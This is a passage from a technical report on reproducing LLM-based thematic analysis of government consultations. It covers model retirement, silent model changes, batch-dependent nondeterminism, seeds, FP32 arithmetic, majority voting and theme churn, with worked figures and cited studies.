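Researchers face the same problem on a shorter timescale. Between 30 May and 11 June 2026, Sarkar tested how consistently open-weight models could extract the structure of a prompt (*How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, 2026). When Sarkar queried the models again on 17 August, their host had withdrawn ten of the fifteen named in the study. The ten included four of the eight in the main ranking, all withdrawn on 15 July. Each refusal included a retirement date, so these were not temporary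 faults.

This example covers only one company, and hosts of open models may change their catalogues more often than OpenAI does. The fifteen also include some models that Sarkar tried only as substitutes for others. The figure therefore shows what can happen but can't be used to estimate how often it does. The weights are open, so anyone who kept a copy can still run the models.

The withdrawals also left an error that nobody can now diagnose. One of the models, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, had failed on all 27 recorded attempts, and an earlier version of the study concluded that the whole DeepSeek family was inaccessible. Sarkar later noticed that the testing software gave up after 60 seconds and recorded the delay as a failed connection, so a slow model would have looked unreachable. This is probably what happened, but Sarkar couldn't confirm it because the model had been retired,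 and withdrew the conclusion. A consultation team might likewise find, two years on, that a batch of long responses had failed during mapping, and be unable to tell whether the model or the team's own software caused the failure.

Most of Sarkar's other results could still be checked because 293 raw outputs had been saved. Sarkar writes that half the paper would be impossible to test if only the summary tables had survived. This favours keeping a complete record over promising that others can rerun the work, at least for hosted models.

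### Keeping the weights of a closed model

In November 2025 Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of every model it has publicly released, for at least as long as the company exists. It says this avoids permanently ruling out future options, and it hopes to make past models available again one day. It did not promise that anyone outside the company could use them in the meantime.

Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but has kept it available to paying users of its chat service and, by request, on the API. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* says that Anthropic intends to grant these requests liberally. Anthropic chose this model largely because users and researchers were unusually fond of it. It made no commitment to do the same for other models, so a department can't count on similar access to the model it used for a consultation.

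For an inspector, Anthropic's promise to keep the old weights mainly means that a rerun remains possible in principle. Someone would still have to persuade Anthropic to load them, or find a court with the power to order it, and an English court would have difficulty compelling an American company. The promise also covers only the weights, and the surrounding software and filters can be harder to restore years later.

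OpenAI offers a more practical but less certain option. It tells developers that "in some cases" they may be able to buy dedicated capacity to keep using a model after its shutdown, and refers them to its sales team. It doesn't publish a price or conditions. A department that expects a legal challenge would do better to negotiate this before it runs the analysis, while it can still choose another supplier. The contract might require the provider to keep the snapshot running until the deadline for claims has passed and any case has ended, or to restore it for a few days if a court asks. It is unclear whether any provider would agree, but a government is a larger customer than most and so may have more bargaining power.

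### Changes behind an unchanged name

A model can also change while it is still available. Microsoft promises that the weights of a generally available model on Azure are fixed and that security patches don't affect its outputs. This promise is useful, but customers can't inspect the weights to confirm it, and it doesn't cover content filters, which Microsoft has changed before.

Anthropic announced a change of this kind in November 2026. According to its *Claude Platform release notes* for 3 November, text from Claude Mythos 5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 carries a watermark, a hidden pattern that lets software recognise the text as Claude's. All three models had been on sale for months, and their identifiers stayed the same. A log that recorded only the identifier would show no difference between a run in October and one in December.

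Text watermarks usually work by using a secret key to steer the choice between plausible next tokens. If a model is about equally likely to name a theme "cost" or "affordability", the key might favour "affordability" in that position. A detector can identify where a long text came from by finding enough of these choices. Some designs keep the overall probabilities the same on average, so the text is no worse, but the words can still differ from those the model would have chosen without the watermark.

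Anthropic doesn't explain in its note how its watermark affects wording, but it does say that text from Claude Sonnet 4.6 might not carry the watermark if the request changes the temperature or related settings from their defaults. This suggests that the watermark is applied when the software picks each token and isn't built into the weights. It would probably have little effect on theme mapping, where the model mostly outputs letters and often gives one letter nearly all the probability. It could affect theme names and descriptions much more, because they can be worded in many ways.

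Providers also withdraw settings. The version of Anthropic's API released on 21 October 2026 rejects any request that includes a temperature. Earlier versions still accept one for older models such as Claude Sonnet 4.6, but the newest versions of Anthropic's programming libraries use the new API by default. Someone who installed the latest library and ran a 2025 script that sets a temperature would get an error, even if the model was still available. They could fix this by requesting the old API version, provided the run manifest recorded it. Google deprecated the temperature setting in July 2026.

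### Detecting a change with test prompts

Anthropic announced its watermark, but a provider might change a model without telling anyone. Sarkar notes that a silent revision would have looked the same as ordinary nondeterminism in that study, and that querying a model by name doesn't prove which weights produced the response. Sarkar cites Zhang and colleagues (2026) as evidence that mismatches between a model's name and its weights occur.

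A department can look for changes in a pinned model with a fixed set of test prompts. Before the run, it writes or collects a few hundred answers that contain no personal data, along with a theme list, has the model label the answers several times, and saves the outputs. It sends exactly the same prompts at the end of the run, and an inspector sends them again before any rerun. The initial repeats are essential because they show how often labels change even when the model has not.

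Suppose the test set has 200 answers and 3% of the labels differ between two runs on the same day. About 6 labels should differ between any two runs of an unchanged model. If an inspector finds 9 differences a year later, there is little reason for concern, because chance alone would produce 9 or more about 15% of the time. If the inspector finds 18, something has almost certainly changed, because chance would produce 18 or more in fewer than one in 10,000 comparisons.

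A set of 200 would often miss smaller changes. If an update raised the rate from 3% to 5%, the inspector would expect 10 differences instead of 6. An alarm set at 12 differences would catch such an update only about 30% of the time, and it would go off by mistake about 2% of the time. With 2,000 answers, the expected numbers are 60 and 100, which are easy to tell apart, and the test takes only 100 calls in batches of 20. These calculations assume that labels vary independently. In ThemeFinder, 20 answers share a prompt, so one unusual reply can alter several labels at once, and it would be safer to count the prompts whose labels changed.

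A more sensitive method compares how often the model gives each output. In January the model might label a borderline answer "cost" in 9 out of 10 attempts, and in June in only 4. That gap is weak evidence on its own, because an unchanged model would show one at least as large about 6% of the time. A test can instead add up the gaps over all the answers and compare the total with what chance would produce. To estimate the effect of chance, the software pools the January and June outputs, splits them at random into two groups, calculates the total gap between the groups and repeats this a few thousand times. If the real total is larger than nearly all the random ones, the model has probably changed.

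Gao, Liang and Guestrin's *Model Equality Testing* (2024) used a related test to compare commercial services offering Meta's Llama models with the weights Meta released. Of 31 services, 11 gave measurably different outputs. The comparison was possible because the weights were open. With a closed model, the only reference is whatever the department saved earlier, so it would not notice a change made before its first test.

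Neither method identifies the cause of an alarm, which could be a new filter, a watermark, different hardware or a new set of weights. The cause may not matter much for a rerun, because in each case the inspector is no longer testing the system the department used. But a department accused of misreading responses would want to know what had changed, and only the provider could tell it.

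## Whether the same request returns the same answer

A team that sends the same test prompts twice in one day will often get a few different labels, even when the model hasn't changed. Some differences occur because services often choose each token by random sampling. The rest occur because a server may add the same numbers in a different order when it is busy, which can slightly change the result. A seed can make the sampling repeatable but doesn't control the order of addition, so a run manifest that lists a seed and a temperature of zero doesn't guarantee identical labels.

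### The lottery for the next token

At each position in its reply, a model calculates a score for every token in its vocabulary, and software turns the scores into probabilities. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give the standard formula, where z_i is the score of token i and T is the temperature:

p_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

Lowering the temperature makes the highest-scoring token more likely to be chosen. In one example with four tokens, the leading token has a probability of 0.45 at a temperature of 2, 0.64 at 1 and 0.87 at 0.5. A temperature of zero would make the formula divide by zero, so software normally takes the highest-scoring token instead of sampling at random.

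At any other temperature, the computer draws a number between 0 and 1. Suppose a model is naming a theme and gives "cost" a probability of 0.6, "access" 0.3 and "safety" 0.1. A draw below 0.6 selects "cost", a draw from 0.6 to 0.9 selects "access", and anything higher selects "safety". The seed determines every draw, although the draws look random. If the seed produces 0.45 and then 0.72 today, it will produce them again next year, and the software will pick the same tokens.

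Fixing the seed reproduces an answer only if the probabilities also stay the same. If the probability of "cost" falls from 0.600 to 0.598, a draw of 0.599 selects "access" instead, even though the seed hasn't changed.

### Why the order of addition matters

Probabilities can change like this because computers round. They store most numbers with a fixed number of significant digits (a format called floating point) and round after each step. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4, 4 and 4, which total exactly 1,012. Working from left to right, it gets 1,004 and rounds it to 1,000. The same happens with each of the other two fours, so the total is 1,000. If it instead adds the first pair and the last pair separately, it gets 1,000 and 8, then rounds their sum, 1,008, to 1,010.

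Real machines keep more digits but have the same problem. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, gives the fullest explanation of how it affects language models. In one demonstration, eight numbers that should add up to zero gave 102 different totals, depending on the order in which they were added. The errors were tiny, but a language model does billions of additions for each token.

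Thinking Machines Lab argues that the timing of a graphics card's cores, which engineers often blame, doesn't explain why a language model answers the same request differently. A card has many cores working at once, and if each added its result to a shared total as soon as it finished, the order of addition would vary from run to run. The lab's researchers say the operations a model needs to produce text don't depend on which core finishes first. They multiplied the same two tables of numbers on a graphics card 1,000 times and got exactly the same result every time.

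They blame the number of requests that the server is handling at once. Servers process requests from many customers together to use their hardware efficiently. Engineers call such a group a batch, but this section calls it a "server batch" to distinguish it from the batches of 20 answers that ThemeFinder puts in one prompt. When the server batch is large, each core can add up a whole sum. A small server batch would leave some cores idle, so the software splits each sum between cores and then adds the subtotals. In the three-digit example, a busy server would get 1,000 and a quiet one 1,010.

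Other customers' traffic affects how the server rounds numbers, so a department that sends identical prompts at 9 a.m. and at midnight can get different scores from the same model weights. The other customers' text is not added to the department's request.

If timing caused the variation, labels would vary even on a department's own machine with no other users. If the server batch causes it, a department can get identical labels by controlling the batch. The experiment by Higton and colleagues supports the batch explanation, since every repeat at temperature zero on their own hardware gave the same label.

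### A thousand identical requests

Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen3-235B-A22B-Instruct-2507, a large open-weight model from Alibaba. The model wrote 1,000 tokens each time and produced 80 different texts. The most common one appeared only 78 times, so two replies picked at random had at least a 92% chance of differing.

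All 1,000 replies were identical for the first 102 tokens, up to the physicist's place of birth. At the 103rd token, 992 replies continued with "Queens, New York" and 8 with "New York City". Each new token depends on all the text before it, so replies that had diverged could not easily converge again. Most of the 80 versions must have diverged later, since 992 replies were still identical after the first split.

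The researchers then replaced the server's kernels, the small programs that carry out each type of calculation on the card. The new kernels were batch-invariant, so they added up a request's numbers in the same order however many other requests shared the server. With these kernels, all 1,000 replies were identical.

The experiment probably makes hosted models look worse for consultations than they are. The replies were identical for the first 100 tokens, and a list of theme letters for one answer takes far fewer than that. However, a reply that labels 20 answers and gives a reason for each label could take 1,000.

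### Which theme labels are at risk

Rounding errors change a label only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows a model answering the same question under two hardware set-ups. At one position in the answer, the model chose "know" under the first set-up, with a probability of 49.75% against 43.91% for "have". Under the second, it chose "have", with 46.65% against 46.64% for "know".

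Near-ties also occur in theme mapping. Suppose a respondent writes "I can't afford the bus", and the model has already written the letter for cost. It must then either add the letter for transport or move on to the next response. If the two options are about equally likely, other customers' traffic could determine whether the response counts towards transport.

In *Beyond Reproducibility*, Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026) measured how much the probabilities change. They ran each of ten questions from a general-knowledge test alongside other questions, in server batches of 2, 4, 8 and 16. They repeated each set-up 50 times, on four models with 8 to 12 billion weights and four types of graphics card. They compared runs only up to the first token that differed, so that the preceding text was always the same. The results were similar for every model and card.

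Probabilities close to 0 or 1 barely moved. The large movements were between about 0.2 and 0.8, according to the results, although the abstract gives a wider range of 0.1 to 0.9. The underlying scores moved by similar amounts throughout, and the difference came from the formula that turns scores into probabilities. With only two options, a small change δ in the gap between their scores changes the probability p by approximately

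p × (1 − p) × δ

This is largest when p is 0.5 and approaches zero as p nears 0 or 1. The table shows a change of 0.1 applied to three versions of the bus example.

| Probability of adding the transport label | After the change | Label at temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| 0.49 | 0.515 | Changes |
| 0.70 | 0.72 | Stays |
| 0.98 | 0.982 | Stays |

At temperature zero, the range from 0.2 to 0.8 overstates the risk of a different label. A probability of 0.70 moves noticeably, but the label changes only if the probability falls below 0.5. At higher temperatures the whole range matters, because a shift from 0.70 to 0.72 changes the outcome of about one draw in fifty, even with a fixed seed.

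Fu and colleagues suggest that one run might be enough to estimate how much the output would vary, because the token probabilities show which choices were close. A consultation team could log these and list the labels with probabilities between, say, 0.4 and 0.6. This wouldn't have worked for CAT, whose model gave very high probabilities even to labels that reviewers thought were wrong. Labels like these should stay the same in a rerun whether or not they are right, so the list could miss answers that officials find borderline.

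Long replies are more likely to differ between runs because they contain more near-ties. If the chance of a different token at any one position is 1 in 10,000, a reply of 10 tokens would differ 0.1% of the time, and one of 1,000 tokens nearly 10% of the time. At the higher rate, about 67 of the Scottish consultation's roughly 700 calls would return a different reply, though often only the wording of a reason would change.

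When a mapping prompt covers 20 answers, a change in the wording of one reason can still affect later labels. If the model words its reason for the third answer differently, that text becomes part of the context it uses to label the other 17. A team could reduce this risk by having the model give all 20 labels before any reasons. The team would need to test the new prompt, because some models may label better when they write the reason first.

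Theme generation is more likely to vary between runs, because the condensation step takes the model's own wording of each theme as input. If two runs word a theme differently, their condensation prompts also differ, so the model is no longer answering the same request. A rerun that starts from the approved theme list avoids this.

### Models that reason before they answer

Newer models often write a long chain of reasoning before they reply, which gives the text many more places to diverge. Yuan and colleagues ran four models, two of them reasoning models, under 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size, always choosing the most likely token. On a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, the accuracy of one reasoning model had a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points across the 12 set-ups, compared with under 2 points for the two non-reasoning models. That reasoning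 model's answers also varied in length by thousands of tokens.

Labelling a consultation response needs much less reasoning than solving a competition problem, so the variation should be smaller. But a department that replaced GPT-4o with a reasoning model could still find its labels harder to reproduce, and it may not be able to turn the reasoning off. According to Anthropic, users can't disable reasoning on Claude Opus 5.5, and its service never returns the full reasoning of Claude Fable 5, only a summary on request. If two runs of Fable 5 gave different labels, an inspector could not find the token where the runs first differed.

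OpenAI gives users more control. *Create a model response*, the reference page for its newer interface, lists "none" as a reasoning effort setting, though not every model accepts it. This setting is worth trying for simple labels, and the manifest should record the effort level next to the temperature.

### Software that gives the same answer every time

The simplest way for a department to get identical replies from an open-weight model on its own machine is to send one request at a time, so that the server batch never changes. ThemeFinder sends up to ten at once by default, so the department would have to change that setting. Fu and colleagues cite earlier work that found differing outputs even from single requests, so the department should send a few hundred prompts twice and compare the replies before relying on this method.

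Keeping server batches small is no substitute for keeping the batch constant, and researchers disagree about whether small batches reduce variation. Fu and colleagues found that probabilities varied more as the batch grew, while Yuan and colleagues found more variation with smaller batches. The two teams measured different things, since Fu and colleagues kept the number of requests fixed and changed the accompanying questions, whereas Yuan and colleagues also changed the hardware.

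Batch-invariant kernels let the server handle many requests at once, but more slowly than the usual software. Thinking Machines Lab timed 1,000 short replies from the much smaller Qwen3-8B on one graphics card. The usual software took 26 seconds, a first version with the new kernels took 55, and an improved version took 42, which is 62% longer than the usual software. The company had put little effort into making the kernels fast.

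The research organisation LMSYS soon added the same feature to SGLang, its open-source program for running language models. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* reports an average slowdown of 34% with the two faster of its three attention back ends, which relate each token to earlier ones. The table gives the times for 256 requests to Qwen3-8B.

| Tokens in and out, per request | Back end | Normal | Deterministic | Slowdown |
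|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,024 and 1,024 | FlashInfer | 31 s | 44 s | 43% |
| 1,024 and 1,024 | FlashAttention 3 | 35 s | 44 s | 27% |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | FlashInfer | 332 s | 485 s | 46% |
| 4,096 and 4,096 | FlashAttention 3 | 380 s | 495 s | 30% |
| 8,192 and 8,192 | FlashInfer | 1,624 s | 2,020 s | 24% |
| 8,192 and 8,192 | FlashAttention 3 | 1,438 s | 1,953 s | 36% |

LMSYS also tested the feature in 50 trials, using prompts of mixed lengths cut from the same long text. The normal mode gave up to 18 different replies to one prompt, while the deterministic mode gave the same reply each time it received the same prompt.

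These timings date from September 2025, and LMSYS hoped to bring the slowdown below 20%. Even at these speeds, the cost is no obstacle for a consultation. The earlier estimate for 100,000 respondents was 72,000 calls, each with about 4,000 tokens of input and 1,000 of output. At 485 seconds for every 256 calls, one card would finish in under 38 hours. The actual time would be shorter, because LMSYS's requests produced four times as much output. At £5 an hour for the card, 38 hours would cost about £190.

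The limits on which models SGLang's deterministic mode supports could matter more. At launch, it covered only dense models, which use all their weights for every token. It didn't cover mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only some of their weights and include many of the largest open models. It also guaranteed identical replies only if a model ran on one card or was split across two. A department should check what the current version supports before choosing a model.

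### When the graphics card has changed

With batch-invariant kernels, a model gives identical replies to the same request on the same type of GPU with the same software. Thinking Machines Lab notes that a different GPU or software version may produce different values. An inspector who has to restart an archived model on newer equipment may therefore get different replies from those originally logged.

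Storing more digits makes repeated answers more likely to match. Most people run models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which keeps only two or three significant decimal digits. In BF16, the number 1.00012 becomes 1. The 32-bit format FP32 keeps about seven digits, so adding numbers in a different order changes the scores far less and rarely changes which candidate scores highest.

Yuan and colleagues tested whether the same request returns the same answer across two types of GPU. With 16-bit arithmetic (BF16), more than 90% of one reasoning model's answers to a set of mathematics problems diverged at some point when the researchers changed the hardware or server batch, compared with 2.2% with 32-bit arithmetic (FP32).

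FP32 needs twice the memory and about twice the time. Qwen3-8B would need 32 GB instead of 16 GB, which is manageable, but a much larger model might need extra cards. Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, a compromise that stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to 32 bits just before using it. LayerCast used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged.

FP32 makes differences between runs rare, and batch-invariant kernels eliminate them on a matching machine. For a consultation that might end up in court, I.T. staff could reasonably use both, but they would have to do so in the original run. If the department published labels from a BF16 run, an inspector who repeated it in FP32 might get different labels simply because the calculation was slightly different.

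### What a provider's seed is worth

Customers of a hosted service can't install kernels or choose the number format, but for a while OpenAI let them set a seed. OpenAI's *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023) told developers to send the same seed and settings with each request and to check the system fingerprint, a code returned with each reply that identifies the combination of weights, infrastructure and configuration that produced it. If all of these matched, the outputs would "mostly be identical".

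OpenAI's own demonstration shows that the same request can return different answers. It asked GPT-3.5 five times for a short news item about a journey to Mars, with seed 123 and a temperature of zero. All five replies had the same fingerprint, but they included four different texts. One diverged from the others at the third word, where it had "Rover" instead of "rover". Another had "NASA" pushing the boundaries of space exploration, where the rest had "scientists and engineers".

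The seed could hardly have helped, because at temperature zero there is no random sampling for it to control. It probably also adds nothing to a run manifest that lists "temperature 0, seed 123", though listing both settings may look safer.

OpenAI has since been phasing the seed out. In May 2026, the reference for its older Chat Completions interface marked both the seed and the system fingerprint as deprecated, and OpenAI warned there that "determinism is not guaranteed". The newer interface, Responses, accepts a temperature but had no seed setting in September 2026, so a team that moves its software to it will lose the seed.

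On Azure, the seed parameter was still a preview feature in December 2025. Microsoft promised only its best effort to return consistent results, and said that requests allowing longer replies would generally give less consistent ones, even with a seed.

Google has deprecated its temperature setting, and Anthropic has restricted its own. Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, returns an error if a request changes the temperature from its default, and so do Opus 4.8 and Sonnet 5. The same applies to two related settings, top_p and top_k, which limit the tokens the model can choose from. Anthropic warned in October that Haiku 5.5 can return this error too.

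A department that moved its mapping from GPT-4o at temperature zero to one of the newer Claude models would therefore reintroduce random variation between runs, with no way to turn it off. It could reduce the variation by labelling each answer several times and keeping the majority label, much as CAT does with several models. If the model gives a label 90% of the time, a majority of five runs will agree on it 99% of the time. But this costs five times as much, and it doesn't help with a label the model gives half the time.

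The system fingerprint is still worth logging where a service returns one. If it changes halfway through a mapping run, something behind the service may have changed. It also changes when the team alters its own settings, so it is informative only if those stay the same. As OpenAI withdraws the fingerprint, teams will have to rely more on fixed test prompts to notice changes in the service.

### The analyst's own seed

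A provider cannot withdraw the seeds that a department's own software uses to shuffle text. ThemeFinder shuffles the draft themes between condensation passes, and CAT shuffles the responses before each model call that proposes themes. Both shuffles happen in the department's code, before the shuffled text goes to the provider.

| Random choice | Who controls it | What to log |
|---|---|---|
| Order of draft themes before each condensation pass | The team | Seed and resulting order |
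| Order of responses before theme generation, if shuffled | The team | Seed and list of response identifiers |
| Sample of responses for officials to read | The team | Seed and identifiers drawn |
| Resamples behind a confidence interval | The team | Seed and number of resamples |
| Choice of each token on a hosted service | Mostly the provider | Settings sent, any fingerprint and the raw output |

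Both kinds of seed can appear in a manifest as the line "seed: 42", which doesn't show what the number controlled. The manifest should name the program and the step that used the seed. If the team sent no seed to the provider, the manifest should record that too.

Using the same seed may not be enough to repeat a shuffle, because the result also depends on how many random numbers the program has already used. If the software waits a random time before resending a failed request, and takes that time from the same generator, one network fault will change every later shuffle. Python's built-in generator and the one in NumPy, a common library for numerical work, also have separate seeds, so setting one leaves the other unchanged.

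The team can avoid both problems by giving the shuffle its own random number generator and saving the order it produces. The saved order is a more reliable record than the seed, because a later version of a library might produce a different shuffle from the same seed. For 2,207 responses, the list of identifiers would fit in a file of about 20 KB.

A team could also try 50 seeds and log only the one that gave the most convenient themes. To rule this out, the department could publish the seed before the consultation closes, when nobody has the full set of responses to try it on. Or it could promise to use a seed it can't choose, such as the winning numbers from the first National Lottery draw after the closing date.

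## How much reruns and model changes alter the reported findings

Ministers read summary findings rather than individual labels, for example that cost was the most common concern, that about 600 people raised it, or that businesses worried about it more than residents did. If a rerun changes a hundred labels but none of these findings, the variation hardly matters to the decision.

In *Stochastic CHAOS*, Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) would, like Timoneda and Vallejo Vera, accept reruns that give the same spread of results. They also want the meaning to stay the same, and they cite earlier studies in which wording varied much more between runs than final answers did. Some of the wording in a consultation report can likewise change between runs, but its themes and counts need to stay roughly the same.

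### How a count absorbs wrong labels

Take a hypothetical consultation with 2,000 responses, of which 600 mention cost according to careful human readers. Suppose the model has an independent 5% chance of mislabelling each response. It gets about 100 labels wrong, missing cost in 30 of the 600 responses and adding it to 70 of the other 1,400. These mistakes partly cancel out, so the expected count is 640. With N responses, n true mentions and an error rate of e, the formula is

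expected count = n + e × (N − 2n)

Errors distort the counts of rare themes most. If only 40 people mention noise, the model misses 2 of them and wrongly adds 98 others, so it reports 136, more than three times the true figure. Cost still ranks above noise, because an error rate that is the same for every theme can't change their expected order. In practice, models make more errors on some themes than on others, which can change the order.

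Reruns would not reveal the overcount. Any two runs would disagree on about 190 labels, but nearly all runs would give a total between 620 and 660. If a department published that range, the range would exclude the true total of 600.

Some evidence suggests that findings can hold even when a model's answers change between runs. *Prompt changes that raise individual-level agreement in language model survey simulations* (2026) reports tests in which models answered survey questions as if they were particular respondents. Across ten runs, two models were almost perfectly consistent, scoring at least 0.97 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, while GPT-5.4-mini scored 0.60 on one measure and 0.77 on another. All 24 main comparisons between prompts still kept their direction on average when the researchers used single runs instead of each respondent's most common answer. The models were inventing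 answers rather than labelling real ones, so this is only indirect evidence about consultations.

### Majority voting and shared errors

A team can label every response three times and keep the label that at least two runs agree on. If errors are independent, the majority is wrong with a probability of

3(0.05)²(0.95) + (0.05)³ = 0.00725

or 0.725%. In the cost example, this leaves about 15 wrong labels instead of 100, and the expected count falls to 606.

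The calculation assumes that a response the model misread once is no more likely than any other to be misread next time. But mistakes tend to cluster on ambiguous responses, such as "I can't afford the bus". In the table, the average error rate stays at 5% and only the distribution of errors across responses changes.

| Where the errors fall | Wrong labels in one run | Labels that differ between two runs | Wrong labels after a vote of three |
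|---|---|---|---|
| A 5% chance on every response | 100 | 190 | 15 |
| A 50% chance on 200 ambiguous responses | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| The same 100 responses every time | 100 | 0 | 100 |

In the last case, the model looks perfectly consistent and voting corrects no errors. At temperature zero, rounding changes only labels that were nearly tied, so a hosted model is probably closer to the last two rows than to the first.

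Voting between different models works better if they make different mistakes, but they often make the same ones. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 sentence pairs had labels from 100 people, who often disagreed. Kohli used a formula from survey sampling to convert k votes, whose errors have an average correlation of φ, into an equivalent number of independent votes:

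k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so their votes were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 pairs, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent. The majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, and the best single model was right 71.8% of the time. On another set of sentences, the best model beat the majority vote by 6.5 percentage points.

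Models also share mistakes on legal questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, against 90.5% for the best single model. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that errors overlap more between models from the same developer and between more accurate models. CAT's voting models all belong to the Gemini family, so their votes may add less information than the same number of independent votes would.

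*Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports better results with a panel. Averaging the ratings of three models over five prompt wordings raised agreement with people's preferences between chatbot replies from 67.0% to 72.5%. When the models picked a winner instead of giving ratings, the gain was only 1.3 points. Messing compared the panel with a single model, whereas Kohli compared it with the best single model. A panel may therefore help a consultation team that doesn't know which model suits its responses. A team with a blind-labelled sample can find out which model does, and might do just as well with that model alone.

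### Four models on a real consultation

In *When Models Disagree*, Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026) tested how changing the model affected the analysis of a real consultation, years after it was held. The US Department of Agriculture had asked for comments on what shops must stock to accept SNAP benefits, which help people on low incomes buy food. The researchers gave 1,260 of the comments to four models. Each model first described the main argument of every comment in one or two words of its own, in response to five different prompts. It then chose from 17 categories that nutrition researchers had drawn up, and repeated this ten times.

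| Model | Themes it named freely, average | Support or opposition correct, fixed list | Theme correct, fixed list | Standard deviation of theme accuracy over ten runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.1-pro | 232 | 93% | 70% | 2 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 237 | 93% | 63% | 1 point |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 162 | 91% | 55% | 3 points |
| Mistral-Medium | 137 | 92% | 41% | 2 points |

Changing the model altered the findings far more than rerunning it. Theme accuracy and the measure of how evenly comments were spread across themes barely changed between runs of the same model, but theme accuracy differed by 29 points between the best and worst models. A department that ran Mistral-Medium ten times would have got ten similar reports, all much further from the human labels than Gemini's. Checking only how well the models identified support and opposition would not have revealed this gap, because all four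 did well at that task.

The four models assigned the same theme to only 30% of comments, even though the researchers had reduced each model's ten runs to its most frequent label. The models' labels were split between two themes for another 49%.

These figures probably overstate the problem for Consult. Each model had to pick one main argument per comment, whereas Consult can assign several themes. The categories also overlapped. "Nutrition", "Health" and the relationship between them were separate categories, so a model could reasonably choose any of the three. The accuracy figures rest on one reading of 150 comments, and the 7-point gap between the top two models could be due to chance. Najera and colleagues also compared rival models rather than successive snapshots of one model, and a routine upgrade may change less.

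Campaign letters increase the effect of shared errors. In this consultation, 475 comments were near-copies of nine templates, an average of about 53 per template. A model that misclassifies one template could shift a count by about 50, and a rerun would probably repeat the mistake.

Changing the model can also alter the results of ordinary surveys. *AIn't Nothing But a Survey?* (von der Heyde, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Mistral NeMo on sorting 5,072 German answers about why people take part in surveys into 22 fixed categories. The models handled some categories better than others, which changed the overall distribution of reasons. Only a version of GPT-4o trained further on human-labelled answers performed satisfactorily.

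### A new theme list changes what the team counts

In theme mapping, a rerun can change how many responses fall under "cost". In theme generation, it can remove "cost" from the list altogether.

Suppose one run produces two themes, "cost", which 600 people mention, and "safety", which 450 mention. A second run keeps "safety" but splits cost into "cost to patients", which 380 people mention, and "cost to clinics", which 290 mention. Because 70 people mention both, the number who mention cost is still 600. But safety now ranks first, even though neither run mislabelled any response.

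Bagal, Ganta and Chellingi (2026), in *Same Feedback, Different Answer*, measured how much such lists change. They gave eight models 100 items of customer feedback, asked three questions about the main themes, and requested ten runs of each. They call their main measure theme churn:

churn = 1 − 2M / (K₁ + K₂)

Here K₁ and K₂ are the numbers of themes in two runs, and M is the number that match. If each run lists five themes and two match, churn is 1 − 4/10, or 0.6. Average churn ranged from 0.62 for Claude Fable 5 to 0.88 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, so even with the most stable model, more than half the themes had no match in the other run, on average.

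Some of this churn reflects a strict definition of a match. In a second set of runs with Claude Fable 5, churn was 0.55 under the main rule and 0.36 under a looser one. The questions also mostly asked for a short list of top themes. Two runs with different fifth themes might each include both themes in a consultation's longer list, so churn there would probably be lower.

Splitting the work into batches didn't reduce churn. Bagal and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.8 on 1,000 items to compare a single call with a design much like ThemeFinder's, in which the model analysed ten batches of 100 and then merged the results. Churn was 0.77 with the single call and 0.84 with the batches. It fell to 0.10 with a fixed set of themes and stored labels, and the counts for matching themes didn't change.

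That last result is less impressive than it sounds because the software had labelled the items before anyone asked a question. Each run looked up the same stored labels, much as a replay would. The experiment shows that a fixed list keeps reports comparable, but it doesn't measure how much the counts would change if a model mapped the responses again. Bagal and colleagues also warn that rebuilding the list could bring back the instability.

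Themes can vary between runs even when agreement scores are high. In *Multi-LLM Thematic Analysis with Dual Reliability Metrics* (2025), Jain, Suh and colleagues had three models each analyse the same therapist's interview six times. Average kappa between runs was 0.84 to 0.91, which researchers usually consider excellent. Six themes appeared in at least half of Gemini 2.5 Pro's runs, five in GPT-4o's and four in Claude 3.5 Sonnet's, but none of Gemini's six appeared in every run.

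These results are hard to reconcile. If a theme appears in three of six runs, 9 of the 15 pairs of runs differ on it. The number of runs in which each theme appears is more useful to a consultation team than the kappa. The prompts also contained a different run number each time, so the requests were not quite identical.

### Close comparisons are the least secure

Small labelling errors matter most when two figures are close. In *Large Language Model Hacking*, Baumann, Röttger and colleagues (2025) repeated 37 labelling tasks from published social science with 18 models. They used the labels to test 2,361 hypotheses, such as whether one party's manifestos were further to the right on economics than another's. Even the strongest group of models led to the wrong conclusion about 31% of the time. Error rates approached 70% when a result was close to the usual threshold for statistical significance.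 The choice of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the variation they could explain.

Consultation reports often compare groups but seldom include significance tests. If 34% of businesses and 31% of residents mention cost, error rates that differ slightly between the two groups could reverse the finding. They would almost certainly not reverse a gap of 60% to 20%.

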